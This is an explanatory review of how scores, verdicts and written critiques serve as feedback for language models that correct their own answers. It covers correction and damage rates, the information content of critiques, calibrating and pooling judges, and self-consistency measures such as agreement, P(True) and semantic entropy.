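# Scores and critiques as feedback for language models that correct themselves: which can be trusted, and why

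## The forms of feedback and how a model uses them

A large language model's first answer to a question is often wrong, and a common remedy is to give the model feedback on that answer and ask it to try again. Researchers call this self-correction, whether the feedback comes from the model itself, another model or a tool such as a code interpreter. Coding assistants do this when they write a program, run the tests and use the results to edit the program.

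Feedback can be Boolean, scalar or verbal. Boolean feedback marks an answer right or wrong without explanation. Scalar feedback is a single number, such as a grade, a probability or a reward. Boolean feedback is scalar feedback with only two possible values. Verbal feedback, or a critique, uses words and may cover where an answer fails, why, and how to fix it.

The Game of 24 illustrates the differences between these forms of feedback. A player gets four numbers and must reach 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 4, 4, 6 and 8, and a model answers (8 − 6) × 4 + 4. The expression follows the rules, but its value is 12.

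### The loop and its three jobs

In self-correction, a model answers a question, something evaluates the answer, and the model revises it. This repeats until the answer passes the evaluation or the model reaches its limit on attempts. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such methods, describes three roles in this loop: a language model writes the first output, a critic model gives feedback based on the question and the output, and a refine model uses the question, output and feedback to write a new output. One model can fill all three roles. When it does so with no tool, reference answer or other outside evidence, the process is unaided self-correction.

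The critic in this scheme has two jobs that are better kept separate. It gives a verdict on whether the answer is right, and it writes a critique that identifies what is wrong and how to fix it. Acting on the critique is a third job, done by the model that revises the answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly divides the process into detecting an error, locating it and producing a correction. In the puzzle, the verdict requires only arithmetic, while a useful critique requires something close to solving the puzzle.

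Many systems put the verdict and the critique in one piece of text. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a model critiques its answer with the help of tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. If the critique indicates that the answer is correct, the loop stops. Otherwise the model receives the question, its old answer and the critique, and writes a new answer. A wrong answer judged correct is therefore left unrevised, even if the rest of the critique is good.

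A model can fail to correct its work even when the feedback is perfect. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a list of required words. After each draft, the program listed every rule the draft still broke, so the feedback was always correct and complete. Each model could revise up to eight times. Averaged over three families of rules, final success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached only 56.0%. The quality of the first draft did not fully explain the differences either. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models started from identical drafts on the word-count tasks, Llama still finished 42 to 77 percentage points ahead. The rules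 concern surface features of a text, so these percentages may not carry over to mathematics or code. They do show that poor results from a feedback loop are not, by themselves, evidence of poor feedback.

### From a verdict to a critique

The least detailed feedback on the attempt at the puzzle is "wrong". It rules out one expression and leaves the model to work out the rest.

A graded score such as "2 out of 10" also rates how good an attempt is, but what it measures depends on the grader. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 4, 4, 6 and 8. The expression 4 + 4 + 6 + 8 comes to 22, which is much nearer to 24 than (8 − 6) × 4 + 4, which comes to 12. But swapping just the last two steps of the second expression gives (8 − 6 + 4) × 4, which is 24. A grader who looks at the distance from 24 would give the more promising attempt the lower mark.

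Some scores can be produced without knowing the correct answer. To get an agreement score, a system has the model answer the same question several times and measures the fraction of answers that match. Systems use this score as a sign of correctness, but a wrong answer can also score well. If three runs out of five produced (8 − 6) × 4 + 4, the score would be 0.6, even though the expression is wrong. A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

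A comparison ranks answers against each other, as in "the second attempt is better than the first", but both attempts may be wrong. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let Me Teach You* that such a ranking gives little information about the quality of either answer or how to improve one.

An error message from a tool partly describes the answer. A calculator, for example, might return "this comes to 12, not 24". For programs, Gou and colleagues give the model the interpreter's message, such as a report that a variable is undefined, along with the value the program computed. These messages report a symptom, and the model still has to find the cause.

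A free critique has no fixed content, so its suggestions can be right or wrong. A correct one is "keep 8 − 6, but add a 4 before you multiply by the other 4", which gives 24. A wrong one is "keep 8 − 6, but multiply it by the sum of the two 4s", which gives 16. Both are fluent and specific, and both start from the correct verdict that the first attempt failed, so the only way to tell which is right is to do the arithmetic.

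Feedback written in words can be closer to a score than to a critique. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this same game in which a model rates a partial solution as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", which works as a three-point grade. For example, after 8 − 6 the player holds 2, 4 and 4, and the right rating is "sure". Gou and colleagues turn the output of a toxicity classifier into the sentence "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", which holds little more than a number and a label.

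### Form and source

Besides its form, feedback has a source, meaning who or what produced it and with what knowledge. "This comes to 12, not 24" is nearly certain to be true if a calculator printed it, but might be false if it came from a language model that did the sum without a calculator. The model that revises the answer receives the same text in both cases. Borges and colleagues note that current models can identify the source of feedback only if the text states it.

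Pan and colleagues treat the source of feedback and its format as separate properties. Their survey classifies each method by what it corrects, where the feedback comes from, what format the feedback has, and when and how the correction happens. They distinguish two formats, scalar values and natural language. Scalars are easy to use in training or for ranking candidate answers, but often carry too little detail to guide a repair, while natural language can point out shortcomings and propose specific changes. Their table of methods lists source and format in separate columns, and feedback from a language model appears in both formats.

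Gou and colleagues add a column for reliability. Condensed to the sources that occur in both forms, their grades come out as follows.

| Source of the feedback | Reliability as a scalar | Reliability in words |
|---|---|---|
| People | High | High |
| Running a program, or outside knowledge | High | High |
| A language model alone | Medium | Medium |

The reliability grades in the table vary with the source of the feedback but not with its form. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gou and colleagues assigned the grades by judgement and, as a rule, gave "medium" to feedback from language models. The grades reflect an informed opinion that trust should depend on the source, and they don't test whether words are less reliable than numbers from the same source.

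An experiment that compares a score with a critique can easily change the source of the feedback as well. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives models feedback in three modes: a pass/fail verdict, the raw output of the checker, and a critique by a language model. For coding tasks, the raw output can include the failed tests and their expected results, so the model sees some of the information the checker uses. Some of the critics, but not all, also see the grading criteria. An informed critic is a feedback writer who can see the correct answer or the grading criteria. If an informed critic's remarks help more than a bare "fail", the improvement may come from the verbal form of the feedback or from the extra information behind it.

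Liang and colleagues divide scores the most finely. They list six kinds of signal: uncertainty estimates, confidence estimates, hallucination detection (a check for untrue or unsupported statements), verbal critiques, comparisons between outputs, and external feedback. The first three are all scalars, and they acknowledge that these are quite similar. Uncertainty and confidence measure the same thing in opposite directions, while hallucination detection usually gives a yes or a no. The list usefully treats comparison as a separate kind, but some of its categories overlap because "verbal" describes a signal's form and "external" describes its source. For example, a compiler's error message, which Liang and colleagues count as external, is also verbal.

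Verbal feedback needs dividing too, and research on teaching has a longer history of doing so. An older scheme that Borges and colleagues cite splits feedback to pupils into verification, which is the verdict, and elaboration, which is everything else. Their own framework separates the source and the timing of feedback from its content, and sorts the content into four kinds. For the puzzle these would be:

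- the learner's status: "this comes to 12";
- the goal, meaning a correct answer or a worked example: "(8 − 6 + 4) × 4";
- procedure: "add before you multiply";
- peripheral information, such as a reminder that each number may appear only once.

Ten further dimensions describe how the feedback is delivered, including how fine-grained it is, how much of the answer it covers and how much of it is new to the learner. Borges and colleagues offer all this as theory and have not tested it on language models. In a well-known review from the classroom research they draw on, feedback made learners' performance worse in 38% of the cases analysed.

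The most recent of these classifications comes from Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026). *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* surveys methods that improve a model through feedback in natural language, and sorts them by when the feedback takes effect rather than by its form or source. Feedback can define the task before any attempt, guide a revision while the model is answering, or change the model's parameters in training. They sort by timing because the same words have different effects at different times. A comment given during a revision helps only with that answer, while one used in training affects every later answer.

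Tayal and colleagues also show that feedback can change form before it reaches the model. Some training methods keep the whole critique. Others use it only to decide which outputs to train on, or reduce it to a score for each reasoning step or to a single number for a preference between two answers.

### Measuring verdicts and revisions

A checker is whatever decides whether an answer is right. A false accept passes a wrong answer, such as an expression that comes to 12 in the Game of 24, and a false reject fails a right one. A sound checker never errs on the property it tests. For the Game of 24, a calculator that evaluates the expression and confirms that it uses each number once is sound. In a self-correction loop, a false accept leaves the wrong answer in place, while a false reject makes the model revise a right answer, which may spoil it.

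Two other rates measure how revision changes the answers. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which calls the damage rate the "misjudgment rate", reports both for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard sets of questions. When the model checked its own answers, the correction rate was 40.8% and the damage rate 7.5%. With a method that looks up outside documents, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, warns against mixing these rates with a judge's false accepts and false rejects, which describe labels rather than changes in the answers.

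The two rates account exactly for any change in accuracy. If p is the share of answers that were right before the revision, c the correction rate and d the damage rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × d.

Revision therefore improves accuracy only if c is greater than d × p / (1 − p). Reitich calculates that at a starting accuracy p of 75%, the correction rate c must be more than three times the damage rate d, and at 95%, more than nineteen times.

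Two results in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show the effect in unaided self-correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B began with 230 right answers out of 1,319. Revision corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers and damaged 44 of the right ones, a gain of 25.5 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B began with 2,921 right answers out of 3,270. Revision corrected 122 of the 349 wrong answers and damaged 159 of the right ones, a loss of 1.1 points. The correction rate was 35% in both cases, and the damage rate was far higher on GSM8K (19.1%) than on BoolQ (5.4%). Accuracy still rose on GSM8K and fell on BoolQ because the model on GSM8K began with far fewer right answers to lose.

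These rates depend on the whole setup, not only on the model. Reitich had two models solve the same 500 arithmetic problems, showing each the other's solutions. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it saw Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it saw Llama's. The help took the same form both times, so the form alone determines little about the result. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the source, because the swap changed both the model that wrote the solution and the model that read it.

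Uptake is whether the next attempt does what the feedback asked. Yen and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge the uptake in 842 revisions. It found that 22% satisfied none of the requests in the feedback, 34% satisfied some at least in part, and 44% satisfied all of them. A revision that satisfies every request can still fail, either because it breaks a requirement that the previous draft met or because the advice was bad. For example, a model that followed advice to multiply 8 − 6 by the sum of the two 4s would get 16.

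Measuring the gain from feedback also requires a baseline, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. The natural baseline is independent resampling, which means asking the same question again with no memory of earlier attempts. If a model solves a puzzle 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, without feedback on the content of any answer. Yen and colleagues compare independent tries with tries that use feedback. Pass@K is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent tries, and Seq@K is the share that it solves within K tries when each new try follows the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Both measures rely on a checker to recognise a success. Feedback is worth the extra text and computation only where Seq@K is higher than Pass@K.

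The usual claim is that a critique gives a model more information about how to repair its answer than a score from the same source does, but is wrong more often.

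## Why a critique says more and can be wrong in more ways

The case for this claim begins with how much each form of feedback can tell the model. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two outcomes are equally likely, so a Boolean verdict carries at most 1 bit. It carries less when one outcome is likelier than the other. If p is the share of answers that are right, an error-free verdict carries on average

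−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That comes to 0.47 bits when 90% of answers are right. Naming the faulty step among twelve carries up to log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, draw the same contrast for training. A reward there supplies a single bit per attempt, while text can locate an error, name a broken rule or suggest a fix.

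Locating the faulty step helps only when the answer is wrong and the model has something to repair. If 90% of answers are right, a critic's verdict supplies an average of 0.47 bits per answer, and locating the faulty step adds 3.6 bits for each of the 10% that are wrong. The average total is 0.47 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.83 bits per answer.

Mistakes reduce these figures. *DIANOIA*, a 2026 paper on systems of several cooperating models, proves that a verdict with non-zero error rates always leaves some doubt about whether the answer is right, and therefore favours feedback from running code where a task allows it. If half of all answers are right and a judge is 80% accurate, its verdict carries only 0.28 bits. A critic that names the faulty step with the same accuracy, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other eleven steps, still supplies 2.2 bits. Its accuracy would have to fall to about 54%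 before the location carried no more information than a perfect verdict, so a critic can be wrong more often than a judge and still be more informative.

A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, more than the name of a faulty step, but those bits describe overall quality. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one calling an answer correct but repetitive and the other calling an answer concise but full of typing errors. Both critiques might be reduced to a reward of 0.8, though one answer needs cutting and the other needs proofreading. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that solutions with quite different logical errors can receive the same score. This detail is lost because graders use the number to rate overall quality, although a single number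 can also show where an error is, as in "step 7".

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics competition in which GPT-5.4 Nano used a sound strategy but counted one case twice in step 5, the last step. The model abandoned that strategy and made a new error after a critique that said the final answer was incorrect and suggested a different counting approach. When a critique instead confirmed that steps 1 to 4 were correct and identified the double count in step 5, the model changed only that step and got the right answer. This is one hand-picked case, and both critiques were verbal, so it is better evidence for locating errors than for giving feedback in words.

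Critiques help some models far more than others. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested six models on questions about cause and effect that they had answered wrongly. Four of the models corrected about 90% or more of their errors when told only that the answer was wrong, and a critique of their reasoning changed little for most of them. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its errors when told only that it was wrong and 91% when given a critique. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 25% and 78%. The test covered only wrong answers, so it could not show how often either kind of feedback would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one.

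### Four claims in one critique

A full critique contains a verdict, the location of the mistake, its cause and a repair. If each part is right 90% of the time, and errors in the parts are independent, all four are right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Without that simplifying assumption, the share of critiques that are entirely right could range from 60%, if the errors never coincide, to 90%, if they always do.

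In practice, errors in a critique and errors in the final choice only partly coincide. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that critique two responses and then choose the better one. Wrong choices almost always came with a flawed critique, but so did 26% of right choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a small model with 7 billion parameters. The paper counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from a human's. Such critiques include some that make true remarks about trivial points, so these figures overstate how often the critiques were false.

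Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of options. A model that guesses between two responses is right half the time, but one that guesses which of twelve steps is faulty is right only about 8% of the time. Critiques are wrong more often partly because the task is harder. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), even a capable model that agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 verdicts about whether a solution met a criterion agreed with them on only 80.7% of the steps to which those verdicts belonged.

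A critic that has the right answer can still give a wrong explanation. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports that critics sometimes held on to their own mistaken understanding after seeing the correct answer.

### Checking, calibrating and pooling

Scores are also easier to check than critiques. A researcher can check verdicts by comparing them with known labels and counting the mismatches, but to check a critique, someone has to decide whether each of its claims holds. Wang and colleagues asked models to do this for 49 critiques that people had already labelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. Accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73% when the models instead compared the main points with those of a human critique, but someone first had to write that critique. As a result, critiques with wrong intermediate steps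 and a right final judgement often earn the same reward in training as sound ones, according to *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026).

Calibration means adjusting a score to match how often it proves right. If only 60% of answers with a confidence score of 0.8 are right, a user can read 0.8 as 0.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains a similar correction for verdicts. Suppose a labelled sample shows that a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. The judge then passes 62% of a new batch. If r is the true share of right answers, 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.62, so r is 60%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the same error rates can be used for other models' answers as long as the rates stay stable. A free-text critique is hard to correct this way because the same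 critique rarely recurs, so there is no record of how often a comment like "you counted this case twice" has been right.

Pooling means combining several judgements. If five independent verdicts are each 80% accurate, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Five critiques have no obvious majority, because they may describe five different real faults or the same fault in five ways.

The gain from pooling verdicts disappears when judges make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, almost the same as its best member. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Repeated answers from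 a single model can also share errors.

### What a mistake does to the next attempt

A wrong score can make a system accept a wrong answer, reject a right one or pick the worse of two candidates. A wrong critique can do all of this and also give the model wrong information for its next attempt.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured how much an explanation adds to a claim. Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. It then saw its own reasoning and answer, followed by a note from "another participant" that named an option. The table gives the share of answers that changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the note.

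| Note | Option alone | Option with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong option, after a right answer | 1.9% spoiled | 20.5% spoiled |
| Names the right option, after a wrong answer | 23.3% corrected | 71.4% corrected |

Explanations made both good and bad advice more powerful. They increased the gain from true advice about wrong answers by 48 points and the loss from false advice about right answers by 19. At those rates, explanations help overall unless false advice about right answers is more than about two and a half times as common as true advice about wrong ones. The experiment covers only one model, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the false explanations to be as persuasive as possible, so unintentional mistakes may do less damage. Even the shorter notes, which left out the explanation, named an answer, unlike a Boolean verdict.

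A bare verdict can also do harm. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested models by telling them that their answers to chemistry questions were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22–32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. They treated "wrong" as an instruction to change the answer. So critiques are more dangerous than verdicts only in degree, and how much more depends on how readily a model changes its answer in response to feedback.

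### Partly right critiques and checklists

The 66% figure understates how useful critiques are, because a critique can help without being entirely right. If four independent claims are each 90% accurate, at least three are right about 95% of the time. A critique that finds the right place but suggests the wrong repair still narrows the search. Calling a correct answer wrong is much worse, because the critique then gives a place, cause and repair for a fault that does not exist.

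Some systems are designed to tolerate critiques that point to the wrong step. In the training method of Zhang and colleagues, a critic marks the first faulty step, and the model tries again from that step and from every step before it. If the real error came before the marked step, some of these attempts can still avoid it. Only attempts that reach the correct final answer earn credit.

Another reply is to break critiques into claims that a checker can test one at a time. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, split each critique into its smallest self-contained statements. They measured precision, the share of these statements that are true, and recall, the share of a reference critique's points that the critique covers. GPT-4's labels for whether a statement was true matched those of human annotators 88–89% of the time, about as often as another person's labels did.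 GPT-4 did slightly worse without a reference answer prepared in advance. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar split, and instructs the model doing the splitting to keep vague and unsupported claims and to correct nothing.

Separate claims are also easier to combine. For Chinese grammar correction, *CriticGEC* (2026) collects several independent critiques of the same sentence and keeps the edits that a majority supports. This suits grammar because two critics can propose exactly the same edit, whereas objections to an argument are harder to match with one another.

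A rubric goes further by fixing the items in advance, as a checklist of criteria that usually each get a yes or a no. Ten items can carry up to 10 bits, and people can check, calibrate and pool each one like any other Boolean. Errors still accumulate. If ten items are each 90% accurate and independent, all ten are right only 35% of the time. But an error in one item doesn't affect the other nine.

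Judges can apply such items very consistently. In tests for the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. A rubric also omits any fault that its author did not foresee, while a free critique can include it.

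### When language feedback speeds learning

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest theory. Its learner makes attempts and receives feedback in words, but never sees its reward. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those that conflict with the feedback. The paper measures difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on the earlier ones. A small value means the learner needs few attempts.

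They apply the measure to a hidden solution of L steps, with S choices at each step. The last column below gives the values for 12 steps and 10 choices. The formulas describe how difficulty grows, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | 12 steps, 10 choices each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S to the power L | 1,000,000,000,000 |
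| The number of the first wrong step | S × L | 120 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 12 |
| The whole correct solution | Constant | 1 |

A learner told only whether its whole answer is right may have to try every combination of steps. If it is also told the number of the first wrong step, it can fix one step at a time, with up to ten tries at each. If it is given the correction too, it doesn't need those tries. Almost all of the reduction in tries comes from the step number, which can be given without prose.

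Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, language feedback is never harder to learn from than rewards if it lets the learner distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Their guarantees require unbiased feedback, meaning that the true hypothesis must on average fit the feedback at least as well as any other. Feedback with random mistakes can meet this condition because the mistakes even out, but a critic that always blames step 8 for an error in step 5 violates it and can lead the learner to reject the true hypothesis. The theory therefore supports the claim that critiques can carry more information than scores, but it largely assumes away the systematic errors that make critiques dangerous.

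*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a method for matching users with language models, and its analysis accounts for misleading language. The analysis gives an upper bound on regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice. One unit of informative language lowers this bound by one unit, and one unit of misleading language raises it by at most one. The harm is limited because the method adds the language signal to a numerical estimate. A model that simply reads a critique has no such built-in limit.

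### Predictions for experiments

A fair test would hold the source fixed, for example by showing a model either a whole critique or only the verdict from the same critique. The argument then makes several predictions:

- Critiques should help most on long answers with many possible faults. They should add little on a question with two options, where "wrong" already reveals the answer.
- The number of the faulty step, without any explanation, should provide much of the benefit of a full critique from the same source.
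- The advantage of critiques should shrink as more first answers are right, and may reverse, because there are then fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil.
- Pooling should help verdicts only as far as the judges' errors differ, and should help critiques only after someone has split them into comparable claims.

The quality of the source should also matter more for critiques than for verdicts. If the accuracy of each claim falls from 99% to 70%, so does the share of right verdicts, but the share of critiques with all four claims right falls from 96% to 24%. Early evidence fits this prediction. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and identified writing feedback as the bottleneck. They found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback. When the only feedback came from a prompted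 model, they found no convincing success except on unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately.

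## Agreement among a model's own answers as a score

A system with no tool or reference answer to check against can still test whether a model gives the same answer twice. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve each question many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and kept the most common final answer. They called this method self-consistency.

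One test question is about Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the stops? The answer is 25 miles. When PaLM 540B, a Google model, wrote only its most probable solution, it answered 40 because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. When it wrote more solutions with some randomness, two of them reached 25, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

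Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard question often has several routes to its right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. A model's right answers should therefore agree with each other more often than its wrong ones do.

### Computing the score

Suppose a model answers a question m times, and n(a) of those answers are a. The majority answer is the one with the largest n(a), and the agreement score is its share:

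agreement = largest n(a) / m.

Only the final answers count, not the reasoning. Two other measures use the same samples. With p(a) = n(a) / m, the entropy of the answers is

−Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

bits, which is 0 when all the answers match and grows as they spread out. The ratio of distinct answers is the number of different answers divided by m.

| Five answers | Agreement | Entropy | Ratio of distinct answers |
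|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.4 |
| 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.4 |
| 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 0.6 | 1.37 bits | 0.6 |

The ratio is the same for a 4–1 split as for a 3–2 split, and agreement is the same whether or not the losing answers match each other. Entropy changes in both cases.

With enough samples, agreement approaches the probability that the model gives its most common answer. That answer can be wrong, so none of these measures is the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If the rest of its answers are split evenly among three wrong ones, at 20% each, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer, but it will almost always pick the wrong one if the model makes the same mistake every time. The model is wrong equally often in both cases, so the result of the vote depends on how the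 errors are spread across different answers.

### The original evidence

Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. LaMDA 137B went from 51.8% to 75.7% on an easier arithmetic set. UL2 20B, the weakest model, gained least, going from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Five or ten samples gave most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues also found that agreement and accuracy were highly correlated on GSM8K, so they proposed low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure.

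Giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned a higher probability did not improve the vote. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote. After an adjustment for length, the solutions' probabilities were so similar that the weights made little difference.

Newer models give the same result. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five sets of questions. After correcting for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

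### Other scores from the same model

A system can also ask the model directly whether its answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to (A). Computing it requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

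P(True) depended heavily on the prompt. Typical scores were near 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt had no solved examples, but with 20 examples they matched how often the answers were correct reasonably well. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right far more often on answers it scored above 50% than on its answers overall.

P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when the model also saw five answers it had sampled for the question, so the score partly reflected agreement among them. Models of every size were better at telling right from wrong in a smaller model's answers than in a larger model's. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model may be overconfident about its own samples, since it generates answers that it already rates as plausible.

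Stated confidence is simpler and needs only text. The model writes a number, such as "80%". *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement and P(True), using GPT-4.1 mini and 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rank correlation with whether the majority answer was right (0 means no relation) was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The test does not establish which score is best, because the margins of error overlap widely and the model gave a readable confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions.

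The basic agreement score needs short answers that either match or don't. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended it to prose, on the reasoning that true facts should recur when a model writes several passages about the same subject, while invented ones should vary. GPT-3 wrote passages about 238 people, and human annotators labelled each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate or not. The best version of the method compares a sentence with 20 other passages that GPT-3 wrote about the same person. A language model answers whether each passage supports the sentence, and the score is the share of "no" answers.

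SelfCheckGPT needs only the text of a model's answers. It scored 93.4 at finding inaccurate sentences, while GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5 at best. A perfect detector would score 100 on this measure and a random one 73.0, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. On the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random detector.

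Manakul and colleagues also kept the form of the score but replaced the 20 sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The result on the harder task rose from 53.2 to 65.3, and the correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The result on the easier task barely changed. The model's own samples were good enough to flag most inaccurate sentences, but a single paragraph of outside evidence was better at picking out wholly invented ones.

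Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and computes entropy over the groups, so answers that differ only in wording count as the same. Suppose five answers to "Who was the third president of the United States?" are Thomas Jefferson, Thomas Jefferson, Jefferson, James Monroe and George Washington. Agreement is 0.4 and entropy is 1.92 bits if the answers are compared by exact wording. Grouping them by meaning puts the three Jefferson answers together, which raises agreement to 0.6 and lowers entropy to 1.37 bits.

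Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment in which Tan and colleagues tested this score with 15 samples per question. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen right answer. AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated every time. A poor result on repeated errors is almost guaranteed, because entropy is lowest when all the samples mean the same thing. The more informative finding is that repeated errors did not become rarer in larger models, and sometimes became more common.

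| Score | What it needs | How well it separated right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Several answers that can be matched | Correlation 0.31, 50 science questions |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | Correlation 0.19, same questions |
| Stated confidence | One written number | Correlation 0.21, 39 of those questions |
| SelfCheckGPT | About 20 passages and a model to compare them | 93.4 for inaccurate sentences, 73.0 by chance |
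| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a way to group them by meaning | AUROC 0.88 for varying errors, 0.46 for repeated ones |

Only the first three rows use the same measure, so the table does not rank the last two against them.

### Is consistency almost correctness?

Liang and colleagues, whose survey classifies these signals, propose a hypothesis they call "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness", which holds that making a model more consistent will generally make it more correct. They reason that if most of the text a model learned from is true, the answers it gives most consistently should mostly be true as well, so discarding the less consistent answers should remove more errors than correct answers.

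Agreement can be high when the answer is wrong, as an example from the same survey shows. Liang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B how many full stops there are in the string `.!..!..!`, which contains five. The model reasoned through the question five times and answered 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Agreement was 0.8, but the majority answer was wrong. The model may have counted the three exclamation marks instead, though there is no evidence that it did.

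The model then answered immediately, once with each of five methods of choosing the next token. The answers were 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4. Agreement was again 0.8, but on a different wrong answer. So the same model can produce high agreement on two contradictory answers to the same question.

The hypothesis gives no reason to expect success on this question. Hardly anyone writes about the number of full stops in such strings, so the training text contains no mostly correct view for the model to reproduce. Voting should be more reliable on subjects the training text covers well than on tasks unlike anything in it.

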